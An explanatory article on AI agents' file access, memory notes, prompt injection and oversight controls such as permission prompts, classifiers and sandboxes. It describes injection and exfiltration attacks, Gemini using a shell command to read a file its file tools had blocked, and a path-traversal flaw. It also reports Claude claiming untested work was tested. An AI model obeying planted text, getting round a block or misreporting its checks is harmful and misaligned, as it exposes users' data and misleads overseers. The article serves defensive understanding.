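# File access and note-taking by AI models: risks, monitoring and data handling

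## How a language model reads files and keeps notes

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. On its own, it can't open a file, save one, or recall an earlier conversation. Products that use frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, can do all of these things because ordinary software between the model and the computer opens and saves files. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, two programming assistants, work this way, as do newer assistants for office work, email and errands.

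An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again until it stops or something stops it. The loop makes a model far more useful. For example, an agent with access to a folder of fifty contracts can compare them itself, rather than only explain how to do it. But the loop also copies private text into new places, and it can lead the agent to act on someone's files because of a mistake or a sentence written by a stranger.

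### One request, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to "summarise the contracts in this folder". The software around the model, called the harness, first assembles a prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists the contents of Codex's prompt: general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the folders the agent may write to, the rules for asking the user's permission, the current directory and finally the user's message. The harness then sends the prompt to the provider's servers, where the model runs.

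To look in the folder, the model has to produce a tool call, a structured request such as "list the files in this directory". Anthropic's *How tool use works* says that the model "never runs anything on its own." The harness runs the request, or refuses it, and adds the output to the conversation. Then it sends the conversation back to the model, which now has the file names and produces a tool call to read the first contract. The harness reads that contract from the disk and sends the text. This repeats until the model produces the summary as an ordinary message instead of a tool call.

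The model never has a connection to the disk. It sees only the text that the harness pastes into the conversation, so a cloud model can read a file only if the harness sends its text to the provider. Bolin explains that Codex also resends the whole history with every request, mainly so that each request can stand alone and OpenAI need not store a customer's conversation between requests. If Codex reads ten contracts one at a time, the text of the first goes over the network ten times.

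By the end of the job, the contracts exist in several places besides the folder. The provider's servers have held them at least while the model was working, and how long the provider keeps them depends on the account, the model and the law. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, Claude Code also saves a plain-text transcript of each session to the user's own disk and keeps it for 30 days by default so that the user can resume the session. The contracts' text may therefore remain on the machine after the user deletes the folder. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes a compliance interface that captures transcripts of sessions on users' machines, so some organisations hold another copy. The summary repeats names, dates and prices, and the user may well paste it into an email. If the agent wrote itself a note during the job, that is another copy.

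### Why an agent needs notes

A model can use only a limited amount of text at once. This limit is its context window, which developers measure in tokens, pieces of text that average somewhat less than an English word. Instructions, tool descriptions, every file the agent has read and the model's own output count towards the limit. The model cannot use text outside the window unless the harness loads it again.

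In a hypothetical example, fifty contracts of 5,000 tokens each total 250,000 tokens, too many for a 200,000-token context window. The agent can instead read ten at a time, writing down the parties, dates and amounts before the harness removes the texts from the conversation. A 2,000-token note on all fifty contracts then takes up one percent of the window. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a feature that can remove old tool results in this way before the prompt reaches the model.

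It also leaves 40 tokens per contract, perhaps thirty words. If the termination clause isn't in those words, the agent will continue without the clause until something leads it to reopen the file.

The largest context windows now exceed 200,000 tokens. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives a million tokens for the company's leading models, enough to hold the fifty contracts four times over. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the research, says notes are still useful because a longer window stores nothing from one session to the next, can't pick the relevant item out of months of history, and offers no way to delete an entry or restrict who sees it. The lack of storage between sessions seems decisive, because each new session starts with a fresh window, however big it is.

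Accuracy and recall also fall as a context window fills up, an effect called "context rot" that Anthropic warns about. The survey cites experiments by Xu and colleagues in which a modest window with targeted retrieval beat a very long window on many tasks. Those experiments date from 2024, so it is unclear how large the gap is for current models.

### Four things called memory

The context window is one thing people call memory, and Anthropic describes it as the model's "working memory". Product pages use the same word for three other things, which behave quite differently.

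One is an automatic summary. When a session grows too long, the software replaces its older part with something shorter and continues, a step known as compaction. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* explains that Claude writes the summary on the company's servers and that developers can supply their own prompt for it. Codex also began with a plain written summary, but its current version passes along an encrypted item, which OpenAI's *Compaction* describes as opaque and not meant for people to interpret. Users therefore can't read the item to find out what information Codex still has after compaction.

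Models also use memory files, which they write in one session to read in a later one. Claude Code loads two sorts of text at the start of each session: instruction files from the user, and notes that Claude has written from the user's corrections and preferences. Anthropic also offers developers a memory tool that keeps such files on the developer's own storage. Where the notes are ordinary files, a person can open and correct them, which is an advantage over an encrypted summary. Anthropic says Claude treats both the instruction files and the notes as context, not as enforced rules. A note reading "never touch the archive folder" makes it more likely that the agent will leave the folder alone, but to guarantee it, someone has to put a block in the harness. A false note likewise influences each session that loads it, and attackers can try to plant one (memory poisoning).

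The last kind is the profile that a provider stores about a user. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. The user can view a summary of this information, though OpenAI says it may omit details. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete memories saved from it, so to get rid of a fact, the user has to remove the memory, the chat and any file or connected source that contains the same information. The option "Don't mention this again" reduces future mentions but does not delete any source.

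None of the four changes the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model turns input into output. Researchers call what the weights hold parametric memory. *AI Meets Brain* (2025) distinguishes it from both the context window and external storage, and *Learning to Remember* (2026) describes external stores as a layer outside the weights that people can inspect and update. Deleting a note leaves the model itself unchanged. Training on users' data does change the weights, and both OpenAI and Anthropic may use conversations from personal accounts to improve later models when the user's settings allow it. Deleting the original conversation would not remove its influence from a model that had already trained on it.

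### Reading, writing, deleting and running commands

"File access" sounds like a single permission, but it covers at least four abilities that can do different kinds of damage.

When an agent reads a file, it risks disclosing the contents, even if no attacker is involved. A folder of contracts may also contain a medical letter, and if the agent opens the letter, the text goes wherever the contracts went. In an Associated Press report that KSL carried in October 2026, Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto said that users can withdraw an agent's access later but that there is "no taking back" what it has already seen. Much of the text may also come from other people. Veronica Rivera of Georgia Tech pointed out in the same report that an agent with access to an inbox also reads what friends and family sent, whether or not they agreed to it.

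Writing to files can corrupt the information in them. A wrong figure in a contract is harder to notice than a missing contract, and a new file can cause harm later, when another program runs it or another session loads it as instructions. Writing can also destroy a file by overwriting it. According to the description Claude receives, the memory tool's "create" command creates or overwrites a file. Anthropic's *Memory tool* recommends that developers return an error if the file already exists, but accepts overwriting as a valid choice. The developer therefore decides whether a new note replaces an old one of the same name, and the user may never learn of that decision.

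The delete command in that same tool can remove more than anyone intended, because using it on a folder deletes everything inside. How serious the loss is depends mostly on whether there are backups.

A model that can run commands can do all of the above. Commands can read, alter and delete files, and on a connected machine they can send files elsewhere, so a limit on the file-reading tool does little unless the command tool has the same limit. The software developer Simon Willison describes an example from November 2025 in his blog collection *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*. The security firm PromptArmor was testing Antigravity, Google's programming tool, whose file-reading tools would not open a file of credentials because the project's settings excluded it. The model, Gemini, then used a shell command to read the file. The block had worked as designed, but it applied only to the file-reading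 tools. Codex has a similar boundary. Its sandbox, a restricted environment, covers the shell tool that Codex supplies, but Bolin notes that tools from other sources have to enforce their own limits.

### Prompt injection and the three conditions

Gemini tried to collect those credentials because a web page contained instructions to do so, in type too small for a person to notice. This was a prompt injection, which is text in a file, web page or message that a model treats as an instruction although it did not come from the user. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) says he coined the term by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs untrusted input as a command. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which someone persuades a model to break its own rules. The victim of a prompt injection is typically the user.

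The weakness comes from the loop, which gives the model the user's request and the text of the contracts as one sequence of tokens. Codex labels the items in its prompt by role to indicate how much weight each should have, but the labels don't enforce this. Willison argues that models can't reliably judge an instruction by where it came from. If a counterparty hid a sentence for AI assistants in one of the contracts, the harness pastes that sentence into the prompt along with the rest.

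The harm a planted instruction can do depends on what else the agent can access and do. Willison's "lethal trifecta" consists of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. If the agent opens only documents the user wrote, an outsider has no way to give it instructions. If it opens strangers' documents but nothing private, it has no private data to leak. If it reads both but can't send data out, it may follow a stranger's instruction, but the data stays where it is. When all three conditions hold, a stranger can plant an instruction in a document and receive the user's private files after the agent reads it, which is called exfiltration. A seemingly harmless action, such as loading an image from a web address, can send data out because the address can contain the data.

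Notes count as private data too. In July 2026 Willison described an attack by Ayush Paul on Claude's ordinary chat product, which has memories of past conversations and a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic had tried to limit the tool to addresses the user had typed or a search had returned, so that an attacker couldn't get Claude to put stolen data in an address. But the tool also followed links on pages it had already fetched. Paul built a site where Claude could spell out the user's details by following one link after another, and he obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw.

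Willison recommends removing one of the three conditions, usually the model's ability to send data out. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which began to reach personal accounts in June 2026, does roughly this by limiting outbound requests. OpenAI says that injected text can still affect the accuracy of an answer. The three conditions concern data theft. An injected instruction to delete the contracts can work even if the model can't send data out.

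In late 2026, people disagree about how dangerous the combination still is. Anthropic commissioned a firm called Trajectory Labs to try 72 injection scenarios on coding agents, and reported that none of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in "auto mode", where software rather than the user vets risky actions. That is a strong result, given that in 2025 Willison could list more than a dozen products that such attacks had worked on. He still wants independent confirmation, with good reason. Even if the 720 attempts had been independent, zero successes would fit a true success rate of up to about 0.4 percent, and they were not independent, because each scenario was tried ten times. Real attackers also aren't limited to a fixed list, and can keep changing the wording until an attack succeeds.

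### Three questions for any case

Products of this kind change every few weeks, but three questions get at most of what matters in any of them.

In the contracts example, the user determined what the model could reach by choosing a folder. In other cases, a vendor's default setting, an employer's policy or the operating system might determine it. A click on "allow" is weak evidence of a decision if the person didn't understand what it covered.

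A user may watch each tool call as the model makes it, or see only the finished summary. The provider receives the requests, but its staff may not look at them.

After an agent finishes, it may leave behind transcripts, notes, copies held by the provider, and files it has changed or removed. Restricting what an agent can access doesn't guarantee that its user will know what remains. An agent limited to a single folder can leave a plain-text transcript that its user doesn't know exists, while one with access to the whole disk might keep a log detailed enough to restore everything.

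## Claude's memory files, from a game guide to a developer tool

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and claimed that it "dramatically outperforms all previous models on memory capabilities". The company wrote that when developers gave the model access to local files, it became skilled at creating and maintaining "memory files" of key information, which helped it stay on track during long tasks. Anthropic's example was a "Navigation Guide" that Opus 4 wrote while playing the role-playing game Pokémon Red, which contained advice such as "If stuck, try OPPOSITE approach".

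David Hershey, who leads the Pokémon project at Anthropic, explained in Engadget's *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay* that he wanted to see how Claude handles very long tasks. A playthrough takes many thousands of actions, far more than a context window can hold, so a player without notes will eventually search the same cave twice. Progress is also easy to measure, because the player wins a badge for beating each of eight gym leaders.

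### Three badges

Forum users soon reported that Opus 4 had got no further in Pokémon Red than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both had won three badges. Some users suspected that Anthropic had praised the notes because it had no progress to announce.

There is little evidence on either side. Anthropic published coding and reasoning scores with the release but none for memory, and it didn't say how far Opus 4 had got in the game. The forum report is second-hand. A journalist asked Hershey in person and posted his answer, which the forum users then repeated.

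Both claims can be true, because a good guide is of little use to a player that can't see where the walls are. Several forum users blamed the model's poor vision, and in December 2025 a commenter on *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* still considered vision one of the big factors. The badge count also doesn't isolate the effect of the notes, because Hershey had changed the harness between the two models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could create any number of memory files, usually to its detriment. On the public stream, Opus 4 had a single file that it hadn't created, so the stream didn't test its skill at creating memory files, which Anthropic had advertised. It seems fair to accept that Opus 4 could write a sensible guide, but to consider it unproven that the guide made it better at Pokémon.

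Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* later compared the notes of two models that are much further apart. After 14,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was still in the second town and had 31 files, including two near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon. It had written down what characters in the game said, whether or not it mattered. At the same step count, Claude Opus 4.6 had three gym badges and ten files sorted into folders. Its notes are plainly better, but Opus 4.6 was also better at almost everything else, so the tidy notes may have caused the progress, or a more capable model may have produced both.

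A Claude model eventually finished the game, but *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokémon* shows why this result is hard to interpret. Earlier versions of the harness limited the memory files to prevent mistakes and included a "Critic Claude", a second instance that regularly reviewed the player's actions to keep it from getting stuck. The developers later removed these aids and made other changes, and nobody knows how the older models would have done with the newer harness. Comparisons with other companies' models are also difficult because, according to *Claude Plays Pokemon*, similar projects with those models use harnesses that give significantly more help.

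In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Pokémon Red, using only screenshots, whereas previous models had struggled even with extra tools. This supports the forum users who had blamed the earlier models' difficulties on poor vision.

### Runs with and without notes

A better test runs the same model on the same tasks with and without notes. Anthropic reported something close to this in September 2025, when it launched a memory tool for developers together with context editing, which clears old tool results out of the prompt. Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that, on a set of complex search tasks, context editing alone improved performance by 29 percent over the baseline, while context editing and the memory tool together improved it by 39 percent.

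Most of the gain therefore came from context editing, which discards old text. If the baseline agent had solved 50 tasks out of 100, and the percentages are relative to that, context editing would have brought it to about 64 and adding notes to about 69. Anthropic reported no run with the memory tool alone, so we can't tell from these figures how notes affect an agent that keeps its old results. The two features also depend on each other, since an agent that has written down the important part of a page can do without the page. Anthropic built the test itself and did not publish the baseline score, the number of tasks or the variation between runs. It also reported an 84 percent cut in token use over a 100-turn web search with context editing alone.

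Anthropic found that written notes also helped with "context anxiety", Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to wrap up its work early as it approached the perceived limit of its context window. Compaction, which replaces the older conversation with a summary, did not fix this well enough. Clearing the window entirely and starting a fresh agent with a written handoff did. The handoff contains the state of the work and the next steps, and the new agent has to work out again anything missing from it.

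In June 2026, Anthropic reported on how Claude Fable 5 and the older Claude Opus 4.8 played Slay the Spire, a card game in which each attempt starts from scratch but lessons from one can help in the next. Access to files that persisted between attempts improved Fable 5's performance three times more than Opus 4.8's. Fable 5 also reached the game's final act three times more often.

This design is better than counting badges because it measures how much notes help each model. But Anthropic gave no scores, and its claim would be true whether notes had raised Opus 4.8's score by 2 points and Fable 5's by 6, or by 20 and 60. The ratio is also unreliable if Opus 4.8's gain was close to zero, because a little luck in its runs could double or halve the ratio. The figure for the final act may just mean that Fable 5 is the stronger player. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report of more than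 300 pages that accompanied the model, does not list Slay the Spire in its table of contents.

Stronger models plausibly benefit more from notes, since choosing what to write down and when to apply it takes judgement. But a single game, run by the vendor and without published scores, is not much evidence for this.

Independent measurements are scarce, and those that exist concern other systems. The website jc-aiwiki summarises two. In the first, which used a method from Tencent, a model explains why one of its attempts went better than another, and the explanation goes into the prompt for the next run. This produced solid gains for a DeepSeek model on mathematics and question answering. In the second, from work on a method called ACE, a single bad rewrite shrank an agent's accumulated notes from about 18,000 tokens to 122, and its accuracy dropped from 66.7 to 57.1 percent.

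Notes also don't help if the model doesn't read them. Anthropic lists an example among the shortcomings of Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5. In that case, Claude risked disrupting a meeting without checking its memory, which contained the solution.

### The memory tool

The memory tool lets any developer add an arrangement like the Pokémon one to an application. In November 2025, the tool was still in beta, and developers had to switch it on with a special line in each request. Anthropic has since dropped that requirement and offers the tool on all Claude 4 and later models. To enable it, a developer adds one short entry to the list of tools and writes the code that carries out Claude's requests.

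In Anthropic's example, Claude is a customer service assistant, and a user asks it for help with a ticket. Claude first requests a listing of a folder called `/memories`, and the developer's application returns the names of two files, one with service guidelines and one with refund policies. Claude requests the guidelines, and the application sends the text, which includes a rule about addressing customers by their first name. Claude then asks the user for the details of the ticket.

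The developer decides what the `/memories` label at the start of each path refers to. It could be a folder on a disk, a separate folder for each user or a set of entries in a database. The developer also decides which conversations share a memory store. If an application uses the same store for all its users, Claude may write down something about one user and read it while helping another.

Claude can request six operations. The right-hand column gives the refusals that Anthropic recommends.

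| Command | What it does | What the application should refuse |
|---|---|---|
| `view` | Lists a folder two levels deep, or returns a file with line numbers | A path that does not exist |
| `create` | Writes a new file | A name already in use, unless the developer allows overwriting |
| `str_replace` | Replaces a passage with another, or removes it | A passage that is missing or occurs more than once |
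| `insert` | Adds text after a given line | A line number outside the file |
| `delete` | Removes a file, or a folder and all its contents | The `/memories` folder itself |
| `rename` | Renames or moves a file or folder | A destination that already exists, or the `/memories` folder itself |

Some of these refusals prevent unnoticed damage. If the line "Status: paid" occurs under three customers, a request to change it is ambiguous, so the application should return an error with the line numbers and let Claude try again with a longer passage. But no command undoes a change or opens an earlier version. To be able to recover from a bad rewrite like the one in the ACE work, a developer has to save the old text before carrying out the new request. This is easy because every operation goes through the developer's own code.

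Anthropic says that memory "lives entirely in your application". The notes are stored there, but their text still goes to Anthropic's servers whenever Claude reads them. For customers with a zero-data-retention agreement, Anthropic says it does not store the data after returning the response.

### An instruction to expect interruption

When a developer enables the tool, Anthropic automatically adds an instruction to the prompt. It includes an order, in capital letters, for Claude to check its memory directory before doing anything else. Claude should then record its status, progress and thoughts as it works. The instruction ends with a warning that Claude should assume it will be interrupted, because the context window might be reset at any moment and anything Claude hasn't written down may be lost.

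This is a sensible way to run long jobs, because if a session breaks off halfway through a migration of 300 files, Claude can resume at file 151 in the next one. Anthropic recommends a fuller version for software projects, in which Claude uses the first session to set up a progress log, a checklist of features and a pointer to any start-up script. In each later session, Claude reads these files at the start and updates the log before the end.

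The instruction also has drawbacks. A model that expects to lose its context has a reason to write down a lot, and "thoughts" is a broad category. Developers can narrow it by adding a line that restricts the notes to a particular topic. Because the model has to check its notes first, old notes can influence new work before it has examined anything else, which is why attackers want to plant notes.

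An honest mistake can do similar harm. Suppose Claude marks a feature as finished when it doesn't work. The next session reads the log, skips the feature and builds on top of it. Anthropic therefore advises marking a feature complete only after testing it end to end. This is good advice, but the same model typically does the testing and writes the entry. Anthropic's system card lists, among Mythos 5's shortcomings, a case in which Claude claimed to have tested work end to end when it had not. A developer who relies on the log might want the harness to run the tests and record the result.

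### What the developer has to add

Since the developer's application carries out every operation, Anthropic makes the developer responsible for the safeguards. It names four areas.

One risk is that memory files will contain sensitive information. Anthropic says Claude "usually refuses" to write such information to them, but gives no failure rate and doesn't define what counts as sensitive. For a stronger guarantee, it tells developers to strip the data before saving a file. That works well for card numbers and passwords with a recognisable format, but less well for a note such as "Ms Ortiz prefers mornings until her chemotherapy ends", which is useful to an appointment assistant and contains no pattern that a simple filter would catch. A developer could have a second model review each note, but that model would also make mistakes.

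Without a cap, memory files can grow until reading them uses up the context they were supposed to save. Anthropic suggests limiting both the size of each file and the amount of text that `view` returns, so that Claude reads long files in pieces. According to the description Claude receives, `view` cuts off text after 16,000 characters, but the developer's code has to enforce this limit.

Anthropic recommends periodically deleting memory files that haven't been accessed for a long time. This clears out clutter but is a poor way to remove errors, because a false note that Claude keeps reading would never be deleted. A developer who cares about accuracy needs a different test, perhaps the date on which someone last confirmed the note.

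The remaining area is the path that Claude supplies with each request. On most systems, two dots in a path mean "go up one folder". If `/memories` refers to a folder inside an application, a request for `/memories/../passwords.txt` leads out of that folder and into the application's other files. Security engineers call this path traversal. An attacker can disguise the two dots and slash, for example by writing them as `%2e%2e%2f`, their encoded form in web addresses. Anthropic advises developers to check that each path starts with `/memories`, to work out where it actually leads and confirm that this is inside the folder, and to reject suspicious sequences. Its example code for three programming languages skips these checks. The examples keep notes in the program's memory, so a path can't reach files on disk, but Anthropic warns that a production version needs the checks.

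### One missing slash

Anthropic supplies ready-made Python and TypeScript code that stores notes on the local disk, so developers in those languages don't have to write the file handling themselves. In early 2026, the TypeScript version had a flaw in this kind of check.

The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-34451 in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities. OSV's *GHSA-5474-4w2j-mq4c* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, attributes it to code that checked whether each path began with the memory folder's name but left off the slash that marks where a folder's name ends.

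Suppose an application keeps its notes in `/srv/app/memories` and old copies in `/srv/app/memories-backup`. An attacker hides an instruction in a document, and Claude follows it and asks to view `/memories/../memories-backup/clients.txt`. The code resolves this path to `/srv/app/memories-backup/clients.txt` and checks whether it begins with `/srv/app/memories`. It does, so the code opens the file.

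| Real location | Begins with `/srv/app/memories` | Begins with `/srv/app/memories/` |
|---|---|---|
| `/srv/app/memories/notes.txt` | yes | yes |
| `/srv/app/passwords.txt` | no | no |
| `/srv/app/memories-backup/clients.txt` | yes | no |

With the slash, the check rejects the backup folder. Leaving the slash out is an easy mistake to miss, perhaps because the check still blocks a request for the password file, which a developer would probably think to test.

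An attacker could exploit the flaw only under certain conditions. The application had to use the TypeScript helper in version 0.79.0 or later but before 0.81.0, which fixed the flaw. A neighbouring folder's name had to begin with the full name of the memory folder. The attacker also had to get text in front of Claude, and Claude had to obey it. The attacker could then get Claude to read and write files in the neighbouring folder, though stealing their contents would still have required a way to send them out. NVD's *CVE-2026-34451 Detail*, the record in the US government's vulnerability database, lists a severity score of 6.3 out of 10 (medium). GitHub assigned the score, and the US agency has not added its own. OSV credits a user of the bug-reporting platform HackerOne with finding the flaw. Neither record mentions an attack that used it.

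A medium severity rating seems about right for the helper, where the mistake matters only if a neighbouring folder's name happens to begin with the memory folder's name. The same mistake could be much worse in code that a developer writes by hand. If an application gives each customer a numbered folder, ordinary numbering produces the overlap, because `user1` is also the beginning of `user10`, `user11` and `user100`. A session for customer 1 could then reach those other customers' notes.

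Anthropic's own first recommendation, taken literally, has the same gap, since `/memories-backup` also starts with `/memories`. Its further advice closes the gap. For Python, for example, it suggests a built-in function that compares paths folder by folder, so that `memories` and `memories-backup` count as different names. Developers can avoid this flaw by using a function of that kind instead of comparing text. They also need to install updates, because an application running version 0.80 still has the flaw.

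### Memory in the Claude app

People who use Claude through its ordinary app never see any of this. Anthropic runs both the model and the storage for the app, and decides what Claude may save.

When Anthropic added a search of past chats to the Claude app in 2025, its spokesperson Ryan Donegan said the feature was not persistent memory and that Claude would not build a profile of the user, according to BGR's *Claude AI Can Now Search And Reference Past Conversations*. Anthropic released memory as a separate feature later that year, first to teams at work, and said it had designed the feature to avoid sensitive topics. Individual subscribers on the more expensive plans got it from October 2025, and free users in March 2026, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). It is now on by default for personal accounts.

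At first, Claude condensed a user's chats into one summary, which it refreshed every 24 hours. On 10 July 2026, Anthropic replaced this with individual entries, sorted into categories, that Claude reads and updates during the conversation. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved, Claude can take this into account in the next conversation. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains the controls as they stood in November 2026. The settings list everything Claude remembers under "Topics", where users can open, change or delete each topic. A correction applies to all conversations from then on. Users can also tell Claude in a chat to remember or forget something.

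This improves on a single summary, where one wrong sentence could appear on a page of correct ones. It also makes a false entry easier to notice, although a user has to check.

The app has firmer rules on sensitive subjects than the developer tool does. By default, Claude doesn't save topics such as health, religion, politics or gender identity. A user can turn on a setting to include them, and a notice then appears each time Claude saves one. If the user turns the setting off again, Claude removes the sensitive items it has saved. Even if the user asks, Claude doesn't save government ID numbers, criminal history, financial account numbers or immigration status. Anthropic doesn't explain how it enforces this, but it controls the app's storage, so it can filter what Claude writes before it is saved, whereas only the developer can do that with the memory tool.

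Deleting information became harder in one respect. Under the old system, deleting a chat also removed its contents from the daily summary. Under the new system, the entries Claude made from the chat remain after it is deleted, as saved memories can in ChatGPT. If someone tells Claude about a friend's divorce, regrets it and deletes the conversation, Claude may still bring up the divorce next month. The user can delete the entry separately, but only while memory is on.

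Pausing memory keeps the existing entries but stops Claude from using them or adding more, while resetting it permanently deletes everything, including the separate memories that belong to projects. To keep a single conversation out of memory, a user can open an incognito chat, which also stays out of the chat history, or turn memory off for that chat before sending the first message. A chat with memory turned off remains in the history, and Claude can still find it when searching past conversations.

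Employees have less control than personal users. Anthropic says that the owner of an organisation's account can't view or edit a member's individual memories, but the organisation's data exports include memory entries, so an administrator may well be able to read them. Enterprise logs record when an owner turns memory on or off for everyone, but not when a member edits an entry, so they won't show who changed an entry or what it contained before.

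In late August 2026, Anthropic warned owners that turning memory off for the whole organisation would immediately and permanently delete every member's entries. By November, Anthropic had changed this. It now keeps the entries on its servers, and they become available to Claude once more when an owner re-enables the feature. Until then, members can neither view nor delete what Claude has saved about them. Unless the organisation has set a retention period that removes old entries, a member who wants one gone has to delete it before the owner turns memory off or wait until it is on again.

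## Coding agents on a developer's machine

Unlike the Claude app, a coding agent works on the developer's own disk, among files the vendor has never seen. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, Claude Code has access to the user's files, network and shell (the program that runs typed commands) because a coding agent is of limited use without them. It can therefore do most of what the developer can do, including making foolish mistakes.

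Three controls limit what a coding agent can do on a developer's machine. A permission prompt lets the user allow or refuse an action before it happens. A sandbox uses the operating system to block access to anything outside certain folders and network addresses. A classifier, here a second model, allows or blocks actions in the user's place. Claude Code and Codex offer all three, but by default Claude Code relies mainly on the classifier and Codex on the sandbox.

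### What runs without a question

At its launch, Claude Code could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Manual mode still works this way. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on individual and team plans started in auto mode from 14 August 2026, with a classifier reviewing actions in place of the user. By November, Anthropic had extended this to interactive sessions on every plan, though scripts and sessions at organisations with its configuration for health data still start in Manual mode.

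In auto mode, Claude can read files and edit most project files without any check. The first time its file tools open something outside the project, Claude Code asks the user whether to allow it. One of the four answers allows all such reads from then on, and another blocks them in every later session.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes Codex's defaults as they stood in May 2026.

| Action | Claude Code in auto mode | Codex by default |
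|---|---|---|
| Read or edit ordinary project files | Runs | Runs |
| Run a command that changes project files | Classifier decides | Runs in the sandbox |
| Use the network | Classifier decides | Asks the user |
| Edit files outside the project | Classifier decides | Asks the user |
| Change the project's version history or the agent's own settings | Classifier decides | Read-only inside the sandbox |

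Codex's commands can change files only in the workspace (the project folder and some temporary folders), but they run there without review, so Codex could delete a week of unsaved work without asking. OpenAI recommends starting in read-only mode in folders without version control, presumably because the user would have no earlier version to restore. A classifier reviews Claude Code's commands even inside the project, but if it approves a harmful command, that command can affect the rest of the machine unless the user has also turned on a sandbox.

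### Permission rules

When the model requests a command, the harness compares it with the user's rules. A deny rule stops the command in every mode, an ask rule prompts the user, and an allow rule usually lets the command run. If no rule matches in Manual mode, the harness shows the command to the user and waits. Anthropic says that Claude Code, not the model, enforces these rules, so a deny rule still works when the model has misunderstood its task or followed a stranger's instruction.

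People write allow rules to avoid permission prompts. A rule that permits `npm test`, which runs a project's tests, is narrow, but one that permits any command starting with `python` is very broad, because a Python program can delete files, open network connections and start other programs.

In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5 percent allow any shell command and another 43 percent have rules that effectively do the same, though it's unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips nearly all checks. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users allowed every command beginning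 with `python`. One settings file always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with no sandbox and no approvals.

### Do people read the prompts?

The usual argument against frequent approval prompts is that people get used to approving them without reading, which engineers call approval fatigue. Anthropic's usage data first showed users approving about 93 percent of Claude Code's prompts, and in August 2026 Anthropic put the figure at 97 percent. It doesn't say how many prompts or users either figure is based on.

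These approval rates are weaker evidence of inattention than they seem. If 97 out of 100 commands are harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve 97. OpenAI's automatic reviewer for Codex, which isn't subject to boredom, approved 99.1 percent of the requests in a sample of internal use, according to Trębacz and colleagues.

Anthropic also points out that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. This suggests that users read the plans. But people reject plans for many reasons, such as wanting a different design, so we can't infer from the gap how many dangerous commands they approve.

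Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

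The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6 percent). The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent), including 800 that the testers approved. It allowed only 6 that the testers refused.

Refusals of dangerous commands fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This decline fits the fatigue argument, but fatigue can't be the main reason testers missed dangerous commands, because they missed about 83 percent of them early in a session. Perhaps they didn't understand the commands, or didn't much care what happened to a test environment. The decline may also partly reflect which testers reached 50 prompts, since those who click through quickly get there sooner.

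Fewer prompts also mean fewer chances to stop an error. In this experiment the loss would have been tiny, since a classifier with a tester behind it would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. But the hired testers lacked the main advantage a real user has over a classifier, which is knowing the project. A developer might recognise `old_data` as the only copy of last year's measurements, whereas a tester would see only an ordinary folder name.

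Anthropic found that experienced users of coding agents auto-approve actions about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often while it works. They seem to have shifted their attention from individual commands to the agent's general direction, which works only if they are watching. Auto mode encourages users to step away. It also nudges Claude to continue without asking clarifying questions, which removes another chance to catch a misunderstanding.

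Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This result is encouraging for auto mode, but it is weaker evidence than the experiment because a model graded the harm, Anthropic did not publish the number of sessions, and users had chosen their own modes. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure the overall rate of harm in either mode.

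It seems right to stop treating an approval prompt for every command as a serious safeguard. The case for removing human oversight altogether is much weaker, and Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production systems.

### What a sandbox stops

A sandbox reduces the number of permission prompts by making more actions safe enough to run without approval. Claude Code has an optional sandbox, which the user turns on with the command `/sandbox`. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* explains how it worked in May 2026. The operating system restricts each command Claude runs and any program that command starts. By default, they can write only in the current project folder. Their network traffic must pass through a proxy, a separate program that checks the destination against a list of approved domains and asks the user about new ones.

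Enforcement by the operating system is stronger than a rule that checks the wording of a command. If a Python script starts a second program that tries to change the user's system settings, the operating system blocks the change, whatever the script looked like before it ran.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reported that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84 percent in the company's internal use. It gives no sample size for this figure, and Anthropic's engineers may not be typical users, but a large reduction is to be expected when routine commands no longer need approval.

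The defaults leave several gaps:

- Sandboxed commands can read nearly the whole computer, including private files in other folders.
- The sandbox covers shell commands only. Claude's own tools for reading and editing files rely on the permission rules.
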